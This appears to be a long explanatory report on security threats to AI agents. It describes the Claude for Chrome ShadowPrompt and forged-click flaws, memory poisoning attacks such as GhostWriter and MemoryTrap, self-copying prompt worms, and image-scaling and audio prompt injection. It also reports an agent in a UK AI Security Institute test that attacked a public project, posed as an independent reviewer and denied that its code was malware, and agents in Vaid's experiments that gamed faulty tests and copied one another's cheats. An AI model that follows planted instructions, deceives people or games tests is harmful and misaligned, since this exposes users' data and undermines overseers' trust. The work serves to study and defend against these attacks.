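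VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at the security company Koi found a way for a malicious site to send prompts to Claude through its Chrome extension without a click from the visitor. The site loaded an outdated component in a hidden frame. The component ran on a web address that the extension trusted, and a flaw in it let the attacker run code there and pass prompts to the extension. According to BeyondMachines, an attacker could then obtain access tokens for Gmail and Google Drive, read private documents and send email as the victim. Anthropic fixed the flaw, known as ShadowPrompt, in version 1.0.41 on 15 January 2026. More than three million people used the extension and could have been affected.

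### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported a different flaw in the same extension, Claude for Chrome (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). The extension has nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. It waits for a click before it starts one, but it does not check whether a person made the click. Another extension can generate the click with a few lines of code and start the task as if the user had asked for it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) compares this to a fake remote control.

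The fault is in the ordinary software that checks whether a request came from the user. The model receives a legitimate built-in task and carries it out correctly. The attacker does not have to plant any text for the model to misread, so training it to resist prompt injection would not help.

Hexnode, which sells device-management software, notes that the attacker must first persuade the user to install a malicious extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai. That takes more effort than ShadowPrompt, which needed only a visit to a website. The flaw also adds less if the extension has permission to read every website, because it could then read Gmail directly. An extension with access only to claude.ai could use the flaw to reach several sites through Claude.

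Anthropic had already reduced the damage such an extension could do. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, the company restricted outside callers to the fixed set of tasks, where previously they could send Claude any prompt. Manifold reported the forged click to Anthropic on 21 May and received an acknowledgement the next day, but TechRadar reports that the vulnerable code stayed the same through eight updates. According to IT-Branschen, Anthropic replied that it had already recorded the problem as part of a larger security effort. It classed a second finding, about a parameter for skipping permission checks, as informative, and an attacker would have needed a further flaw to exploit it.

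The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that both mechanisms were still there. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July, and by 16 July Hexnode had found no public report of a real attack.

### How a software project becomes a set of entry points

Coding agents read large amounts of material by strangers, and they run programs as a normal part of their work. They often do so on a developer's computer, which may also hold login keys for servers and cloud accounts. Four kinds of material matter most:

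| Entry point | Who can write to it | How it can lead to an action |
|---|---|---|
| Code and documentation | Anyone whose work the project includes | The agent follows the setup steps or reads a comment as guidance |
| Issues and pull requests | On many public projects, anyone with an account | The agent runs the steps in a report to reproduce a fault |
| Configuration files | The project's contributors, or whoever published the copy that the user downloaded | The agent loads them as standing instructions or as settings |
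| Packages | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account | Installing or using the package can run its code |

An issue is a problem report, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Configuration files deserve special care because many coding agents treat them as instructions from the project's owner. Some of these files also control which tool servers an agent starts or which commands it may run without asking. A malicious skill can exploit the same trust (see "What do tool servers and skills add as ordinary software?").

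Packages are dangerous for a different reason, because once a package's code is running, the attack no longer depends on the model reading and following malicious text. Willison gives the example of a package whose instructions say to fetch some model files before testing it, using a second package that also steals data. Real projects often need a step like this, so the agent might not detect a problem unless it examined the second package. Willison doubts that any automatic check on an agent's commands could reliably stop this.

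In July 2026 an AI agent's attack through a public software project reached an outside user. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could solve hacking challenges. It had given them internet access and turned off the safety classifiers that normally block hacking. According to Willison's summary of the institute's report, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 appears to have mistaken the project for part of its challenge. It opened a pull request containing malicious code and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and approve it. It also filed an issue with a hidden instruction for coding agents to run a setup script.

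An outside user suspected the code was malicious and tested it, which briefly gave the agent access to that user's sandbox. Another person warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, and the agent denied it. The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. The case confirms that a stranger with only a GitHub account can place hostile material at two of the entry points in the table. It is weaker evidence that coding agents fall for such material, because the user known to have run the code already suspected it.

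### When a safety check blocked the cleanup

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides, instead of the user, whether each command may run. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026. Later that month, Johann Rehberger published the archive attack described earlier, in which Claude Code ran ordinary code that loaded a hostile file ("Why does giving a language model tools open new ways in?"). Rehberger reported that the attack worked 80% of the time with Claude Opus 5 in auto mode.

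According to Willison, in a few runs the agent identified the malware after it had started and tried to shut it down. Auto mode's classifier blocked that command, although it had allowed the action that started the malware. The likely reason is that the first action looked like routine work, whereas forcibly ending a process looks destructive without information about the agent's reason for doing it.

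Willison first presented the case as prompt injection, but called it a "confused environment attack" after a reader objected that the model had followed no malicious instruction. The objection is right, because the attacker had only changed what a harmless instruction would do.

The label affects how people should read safety tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 indirect prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, including Opus 5. That result and Rehberger's can both be correct, because the evaluation covered attacks that plant instructions and Rehberger's attack planted a file. A user who wants to know whether a stranger can take over the agent needs both results ("How often do the attacks succeed, and how often do they happen?" compares such figures).

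### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An internal AI tool played some part in the preparations. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, and Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, sets out the sequence:

- **June:** An engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
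- **September:** The attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, they asked this engineer to download a set of code files onto a company computer as a test. The files contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.
- **20 October:** The attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token that gave permission to deploy software on Binance's systems.
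- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to log in to the other computer, deployed a program and reached the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

The theft and its approximate size are well established. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, put the loss at about $6.3 billion. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

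The account of how the break-in unfolded comes from Binance's own investigation, which the company called preliminary. Binance has an interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated, although the report also includes embarrassing details, such as the token on the engineer's computer. In late November the company hired Google's Mandiant and two other firms to review its security procedures, according to *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026).

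The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea denies involvement.

The AI tool's role is the least certain part of the attack. In a statement quoted by Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The phrase could mean that the attackers altered the tool's software, planted text that its model followed, or used an employee's account to run the tool as designed. Only planting text would be prompt injection. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two computers without the tool.

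Binance says that the tool helped the attackers reach two engineers' computers, and that they took the money nine days later with stolen credentials and a malicious script. Some reports give the tool a larger role than this account supports. Constantin, for example, writes that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues more cautiously in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI tool. Segal says the poisoned installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and that "none of it required a model". Segal also considers this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own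 AI tools.

This view fits the published sequence of events, but Segal was not part of the investigation. Segal's company also sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, which were part of this attack. AI also appeared in the story as bait. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reports that the first engineer came across the tampered installer while searching for a popular AI coding tool. That step required only demand for such tools, so it does not contradict Segal.

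The fake coding test resembles the hostile projects that coding agents face. The engineer and the agent both download a stranger's code and run it on a computer with access to other systems, because running code is part of their job. The engineer did this after weeks of persuasion, but an agent may do it several times a day in response to routine requests.

### What greater autonomy changes

An autonomous agent asks its user for approval less often, which can make the same flaw more serious. By default, Claude for Chrome asks for permission before it acts, so a forged click produces a request that the user can refuse. In the mode then called "Act without asking", the task runs without a request. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity in the default mode and critical in "Act without asking" mode.

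How well an approval request protects people depends on whether they read it. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculates that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the study supports a feature of Anthropic's own product and people may be less careful in a paid test than on their own computers. Asking a person to approve every step seems to wear out their attention, so replacing routine approvals with an automatic check may lose little and could be safer. The loss is greater in unusual situations. When auto mode refused to let the agent stop Rehberger's malware, a person watching could have overruled it.

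*AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) recommends keeping human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as refunds or changes to a live system. Whether an action needs approval would depend on how much damage it could do, not on how confident the model sounds.

Greater autonomy also means longer chains of action, and so more chances for an attack to succeed. If each outside item that an agent reads has a probability *p* of taking it over, the chance of at least one takeover in *n* items is

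**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose, using invented figures, that one item in 10,000 is hostile and 5% of hostile items succeed, which makes *p* five in a million. An agent that reads 20 items then has about one chance in 10,000 of being successfully attacked. If it reads 20,000 items over months of unattended work, the chance is about 9.5%. The attack surface, as Manadhata and colleagues define it, is the same in both cases because it measures entry points, not how often outsiders' material passes through them.

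The formula treats the items as independent, so it can overstate or understate the risk. A model that resists one copy of a planted text will probably resist the next, so repeats add less risk than the formula implies. But attackers can put hostile text where agents are most likely to look, and one success can affect everything the agent does afterwards. RK describes a model that summarises a stranger's document and passes the summary to a second agent with permission to change a live system. The stranger then has influence over that system that nobody granted. Text saved in an agent's memory can carry this influence into later tasks ("What do stored memory and messages between agents add?").

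Long chains are also harder to reconstruct afterwards. RK points out that an agent may choose different steps each time it does the same task, and that many teams do not record its intermediate decisions in enough detail to show what it did and why. In the AI Security Institute's most serious case, the agent's campaign against the software project lasted about a day and a half.

An agent that works unattended also needs credentials that remain valid while its user is away. A person might log in to a payment system for five minutes to make one transfer, but an agent that handles payments all day keeps its access all day, and anyone who takes over the agent gains that access too. According to RK, developers often give agents broad access keys because this is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, then keep the same keys in the finished product. An agent that only has to look up customer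 records may therefore be able to change or delete them.

RK argues that a better model would not eliminate any of these weaknesses, because they are in the surrounding system. That is true of access keys and missing records, but less true of planted text, since a model that follows such text less often lowers *p* for every item it reads.

The Binance theft shows how attackers can exploit standing access. The deployment token and the stolen credentials led them to a service that could already authorise payments, so they did not need the private keys to the company's wallets. The company found no evidence that they had obtained those keys. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network connections, monitoring them, and keeping login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. A coding agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop often has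 access to those login keys and credentials.

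## What do stored memory and messages between agents add?

An agent without stored memory starts each task with a fresh context, so text that a stranger plants in one task has no direct effect on the next. Stored memory can carry that text into later tasks, and messages can carry it to other agents. Memory is an untrusted data item in Manadhata and colleagues' sense, because when an agent saves an outsider's email or web page, the outsider has in effect written to its memory. Attackers may also want to steal the private data that memory holds, as in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude.

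### How a common memory design works

A widely used design comes from *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023). The paper built a simulation, not an attack. Its 25 characters live in a small virtual town, where they go to work, chat and plan their days, and a language model generates what they do. A character's full history would not fit in the model's context, so the researchers gave each one a memory with three parts:

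- The memory stream is a running list of everything the character observes, in plain sentences with timestamps.
- Retrieval scores every memory against the current situation and places the top-scoring ones in the context.
- Reflection happens two or three times per simulated day. The model draws general conclusions from recent records, and the software saves them in the stream as new memories. From notes about a character reading and writing, for example, the model concluded that he was dedicated to his research.

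The retrieval score has three terms:

**score = recency + importance + relevance**

The recency score falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the software last retrieved the memory. For importance, the model rates each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The formula allows a separate weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all three to 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

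Suppose an office assistant has two memories about where to send invoices. The true one is an hour old and records a routine remark. The planted one came from a stranger's email a day ago and describes an urgent change of address after a fraud. With invented values for importance and relevance, the scores are:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, 24 hours old | 0.995²⁴ = 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.59 |
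| True, 1 hour old | 0.995 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.10 |

The software retrieves the planted memory first. The original system also rescales each term to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them, so real scores would differ. Aging does little to prevent this retrieval. The planted memory would outrank a true memory that is always an hour old for about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, and each retrieval would reset the planted memory's age.

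The formula does not account for who supplied the text. An attacker can raise the importance score by making the text sound important, and the relevance score by using words the user is likely to use later.

Reflection can make a planted memory harder to remove. The reflections in Park's system keep pointers to the records behind them, so an investigator could trace a false conclusion to its source. But deleting the source would leave the conclusion in place. Park's paper warned of "memory hacking", in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it did not.

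### Poisoning a memory by email

Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's stored memory so that it influences later tasks. The early experiments gave the attacker a lot of access. In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could write directly to the memory store. In the later MINJA attack, the attacker only had to talk to the agent as a user would, and Chu reports that 98.2% of attempts got a false record stored.

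Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that a stranger normally has neither kind of access. Their attack, GhostWriter, needs only an email address to write to. It relies on indirect prompt injection to get in, and has two phases:

1. The attacker sends the user an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent processes incoming mail by itself and saves the new address.
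2. Days later, the user asks the agent to write to that colleague. The agent looks up the address in its memory and sends the message to the attacker.

The attacker can make retrieval more likely by wording the email like requests that office workers often make. Torres and colleagues used a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron to estimate which requests are common. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the planted texts entered memory and about 60% later took effect.

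The agents in this setting save nearly everything they process, which makes the 98% figure less surprising. The 60% figure is more worrying. It also covers an attack that may contain no visible command, since an assistant ought to save information such as a notice about a changed address.

### Memories that lie dormant

Commercial assistants are more selective about what they save. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a hostile document could make six models save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for uploading exported files to a certain site. They inserted one attack template, which a language model had refined by trial and error, into news articles, legal filings, code and other documents.

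They measured the stages separately. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions when the model itself decides what to save. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
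| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ most at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved these memories but often acted on ones already stored. It saved false preferences and beliefs much more readily, in 64.2% of attempts. When attacks had to pass through all the stages, their success rate on related requests ranged from 3% to 66% for changing actions and from 41% to 73.9% for changing conversation.

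These differences come partly from the setup each model runs in. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude resisted fairly well even under the more permissive setups, so its safety training probably accounts for part of its resistance.

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the live websites. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked these cases from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that the problem existed in real products but don't measure how often the attack would succeed in general. All six models now have successors.

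### Why a single-session test misses the attack

A normal test of prompt injection gives an agent a hostile document and ends after that session. It can miss a planted memory, which may have no effect until a later session, when the user's request is genuine and no hostile document is present. The agent then reads the planted text from its own memory, often after a model has rewritten it as one of the user's preferences.

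To test a false memory, the tester also has to make a related request later. In Pulipaka's experiments with agents, the memory system retrieved the false memory for at least 94% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text over time in *MemoryDojo*. They joined ordinary tasks, such as banking and booking travel, into 155 sequences, some with 60 task sessions. They added a hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five open-source memory systems.

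The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work. The first figure in each cell is for a hostile text written without regard to the memory system, and the second is for a text that a language model revised through practice runs on that system.

| Memory system | Success in the planting session | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% → 19.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
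| Graphiti | 23.1% → 4.3% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% → 25.8% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% → 9.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% → 24.7% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

For Mem0, the revised text was less than half as effective as the original in the planting session, but it affected 2.7 times as many sequences. A test that ended with the planting session would have missed this. The attack has many chances per sequence in the last column, so it is fairer to compare one planting session with an average later task. By that measure too, the revised text was more effective in later tasks than in the planting session with all five systems.

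Results differ between the memory systems because they store and retrieve text differently. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each session, and the unrevised text survived this step only 60.8% of the time. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but it retrieves short statements about how people and things are related, and these often left out the hostile part.

Successful attacks also leave copies in memory, because an agent that obeys a planted memory then saves a record of what it did. That record can look like an established practice. With Letta, the share of poisoned retrievals that contained both the original text and a later copy rose from 21.0% to 52.9% after the revision. Someone cleaning up such a memory therefore has to find the copies as well (see "What reduces the exposure, and at what cost?").

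### Does a full memory protect an agent?

Most of these agents started with an empty memory, which makes the attack look more effective. Yang and colleagues also ran sequences in which the agent had first saved about 48 harmless conversations. The planted text then had to compete with them for retrieval, and it affected fewer later tasks with every system. It affected no later tasks with Letta and 5.3% of them with Memora, although 45.2% of the Memora runs still had at least one affected task.

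An earlier experiment on older models had a similar result. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that starting GPT-4o-mini with correct, relevant memories cut the share of successful injections to 25%. With a Llama model, the attack failed every time, even when the false record entered the memory. Tests on empty memories probably overstate the danger to someone who has used an assistant for a year, but are more accurate for a new user.

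An agent that is better at retrieving useful records from memory may be easier to poison, because it can retrieve planted records the same way. Dash, Ge and colleagues make this argument in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), which compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes was more vulnerable to every class of attack. It has looser rules about what to save, and it loads its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of each session without checking it.

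The results in *MemoryDojo* partly match this. A-MEM and Memora correctly answered the most questions about the harmless conversations (76.9% and 75.0%), but the attack also affected the most runs on these two systems. Graphiti came close on the questions, with 70.2%, but the attack affected only 12.9% of its runs, against 31.5% for A-MEM. So there is a trade-off, but it is much smaller for some designs than for others.

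Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that cross sessions. *MemoryDojo* and several other benchmarks have since begun to cover such attacks.

### MemoryTrap: rewriting Claude Code's memory

Claude Code keeps notes about the user's preferences and projects in ordinary text files. Researchers at Cisco found that the version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their attack, which they named MemoryTrap, had three steps:

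1. The user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. The agent offers to install the packages that the project needs, and the user agrees.
2. A script in one package runs during installation. It overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context before every prompt.
3. The script also edits the settings of the user's command line, so that Claude Code starts with its memory on even if the user has turned it off.

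When the researchers then asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it. It gave no warning. The effect survived restarts and extended to every project on the computer.

Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it regards the user, and any script running as the user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is conventional in computer security and partly reasonable here, because a script that can rewrite a memory file can usually also steal the key without waiting for the user to ask for advice. But by rewriting the memory, an attacker can keep influencing the user after the package is gone, through advice that appears to come from a trusted assistant.

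Some descriptions of the case claim more than was demonstrated. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Idan Habler of Cisco, says that a single poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). In its own account, Cisco demonstrates the spread across sessions and projects, and mentions bad practices reaching a user's teammates only as a possible consequence.

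### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning in everyday use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a favourable memory of a company. They came from 31 companies in finance, health, law and other industries, including one that sold security products.

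Most of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate such buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

This route delivers the prompt as the user's own message, whereas planted text usually arrives as outside data. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from outside data would therefore follow the prompt.

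Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot. The attempts still show that businesses consider the method worth trying. Biased recommendations are hard to notice because an unbiased assistant might have named the same company.

### Prompts that copy themselves

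Agents increasingly work in groups where one agent's output becomes another's input, so an attacker can use any message to target the agent that receives it. In Park's simulated town, news of a Valentine's Day party spread from one character to thirteen in two simulated days through conversation alone. An attacker's message can spread the same way if it includes a request to pass it on.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II, a 2024 experiment, with showing that self-copying prompts could spread through applications built on language models, like a computer worm. Prompt Infection, also from 2024, then showed that hostile instructions could pass directly from model to model in a group of agents. A self-copying prompt contains a harmful request and an instruction to include the whole prompt in the next message. If the receiving model follows both, it carries out the request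 and passes the prompt to the next model.

Stored memory makes such a worm much more durable. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an infection in three phases:

1. An infected agent talks a second agent into saving the attacker's text in a file of standing instructions. The exchange can take several turns, and the infected agent tries again if the first attempt fails.
2. The second agent's software loads the file at the start of every session, and the model treats its contents as authoritative. The file also points the agent to content that the attacker can update later, without infecting the agent again.
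3. The second agent adds the full text to its replies in shared channels, where other agents read it.

The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also spreads through saved files. It crosses between several real-world agent frameworks without any user action. A defence that works in only one product would therefore not contain it.

A simple calculation shows why memory matters so much for spread. If an infected agent sends *m* messages per session, stays infected for *s* sessions, and each message takes over its reader with probability *q*, it infects about

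**R = m × s × q**

other agents. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose, with invented figures, that *m* is 5 and *q* is 4%. An infection that disappears at the end of the session gives R = 5 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.2 and soon fades. If memory keeps it alive for ten sessions, R is 2, and the number of new infections doubles with each generation until the worm starts to run out of agents to infect. The model has not become any easier to fool in the second case.

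The formula assumes that each message reaches a new agent and that all agents are equally vulnerable. Real groups may do better, because agents often talk to the same few partners, or worse, because agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another when nobody is trying to spread it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or, against its instructions, write code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

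Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents (6%) cheated.

When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when agents saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

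Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

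The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

The cheats were working code in a shared record and contained no instruction to copy them. An attacker who could place one bad example there might influence a whole team of agents, and a filter that searches messages for planted commands would miss it. Blocking the bad submission would not be enough either if other agents could still read it.

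But copying a cheat differs from obeying an attacker, because the cheat helped the agents pass a test that honest code could not pass, whereas sending a user's files to a stranger does nothing for the task. Vaid did not test whether agents copy behaviour of that kind. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat the researcher had planted, and all used programming problems with one faulty test.

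The cheating did not always persist, either. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The cheating mostly depended on having the example in view, whereas a worm that writes itself into memory files is built to survive a handover to a new agent.

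## What do models that take images, sound and robot sensors expose?

Ordinary software can search the text a model receives from a stranger's email or web page for suspicious wording. Many models now also accept photographs, recordings and live input from cameras and microphones. Anyone who can hold up a sign near the camera or play a sound near the microphone can put data into the model's context without an account or email address.

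### How pictures and sounds join the text

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. For text, the software looks up one vector for each token. A picture has no tokens, so it needs a second network, called an encoder:

1. The software shrinks the picture if it is too large and typically divides it into small squares.
2. The encoder computes vectors that represent what the squares show.
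3. A further component, the adapter, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words.
4. The software places them in the same sequence as the vectors for the text.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of robots guided by such models, express this as a formula. In simplified notation, it is

**y = L(V(I), T(p))**

Here V encodes the image I, T turns the written prompt p into vectors, and L is the language model that produces the output y. A filter that checks only p will miss an instruction in I.

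Sound can enter in a similar way. Some models use an adapter, while others match each short stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list and treat that entry as an extra word (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*). Older voice systems first transcribed speech, so a text filter could check the transcript. Many newer models skip transcription because it adds delay and loses information such as tone of voice.

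A developer can still run a separate program that extracts any words from a picture or recording and checks them, but this works only if the program can find the words.

### Readable words and invisible changes

The simplest attack is to write an instruction in an image. The model reads it much as it reads typed text, so this is a form of indirect prompt injection. Agents that work from screenshots are open to the same attack.

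An adversarial example contains no readable instruction. It is an input with small numerical changes, calculated to make a model produce the wrong result. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million values between 0 and 255. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, usually let each value change by at most 8, which is hard for a person to notice. Within that limit, they looked for the altered picture x that best solved this problem:

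**maximise similarity(V(x), V(target))**

The attacker chooses what the model should recognize in an image. Because pixel values can change in tiny steps, the attacker can use calculus to work out how to adjust all three million of them at once. After 15,000 rounds of adjustment, the model's image encoder may represent a photograph of one person much as it would a photograph of another.

Text cannot be changed in steps as small as those possible in an image. An attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but cannot move 3% of the way between them, so they have to try whole replacements, which a reader can see. In 2023, Carlini and Nasr reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the automated text attacks of the time could not reliably overcome a model's safety training, even when a brute-force search showed that a suitable text existed. Small changes to images overcame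 the training easily. Carlini and Nasr expected better text attacks to narrow the gap.

Chen and colleagues found some support for this explanation in audio models. Their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average against most models, but only 15% to 42% of the time against SpeechGPT, which reduces all sound to 1,000 possible tokens. Two similar models with more than 16,300 audio tokens were much easier to attack. SpeechGPT is only one model, so other differences could have contributed.

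### The image-scaling attack

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which showed how to hide text in a picture so that the model can read it but the user cannot. The attack exploits the first step above, in which the software shrinks a large picture.

Suppose an application shrinks a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 before passing it to a model. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 block and discards the other 15. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, 6.25% of the original, controls the whole picture that the model receives.

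The change can be hard to see at full size. Take a dark area with a brightness of 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, and raise the one pixel that the software will keep to 180. From a normal viewing distance, the eye blends the block to about

**(15 × 20 + 180) / 16 = 30**

This still looks nearly black, but the model receives a value of 180. By choosing which blocks to change, the attacker can write pale letters that appear only in the smaller copy.

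Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. A common one, bicubic interpolation, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them more weight, so the attacker changes those with the most weight. In the example above, a plain average would give the model 30, the same value a person sees. But Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of method for protection, because the attack is not limited to the common methods.

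The company demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the text in the reduced copy led the assistant to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant was connected to Zapier's tool server in a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically, so the user had no chance to refuse.

The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture, which made the deception harder to spot. Trail of Bits gives no success rates. It recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model will receive, and requiring confirmation for sensitive tool calls. Black Hat Europe's summary of a 2025 talk on the attack extends the concern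 to audio conversion and other processing done before the model receives its input.

### Commands in sound

Early voice assistants acted on commands from any voice. In January 2017 a television presenter quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, and the broadcast set off orders from viewers' own devices. The same year, researchers demonstrated DolphinAttack, which carries spoken commands on ultrasound that people cannot hear. The electronics of many microphones turn the ultrasound back into a signal that the assistant recognises as speech.

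Those assistants matched speech to a fairly simple set of commands, whereas current audio models can also follow instructions in a recording that the user only wanted analysed. Chen and colleagues studied this with an attack called AudioHijack. A user gives the assistant a recording, such as a meeting or a song, without knowing that an attacker has altered it. The alterations, which resemble a slight echo, push the model to begin its reply with words the attacker chose. The model may then act on those words as if the user had requested the action.

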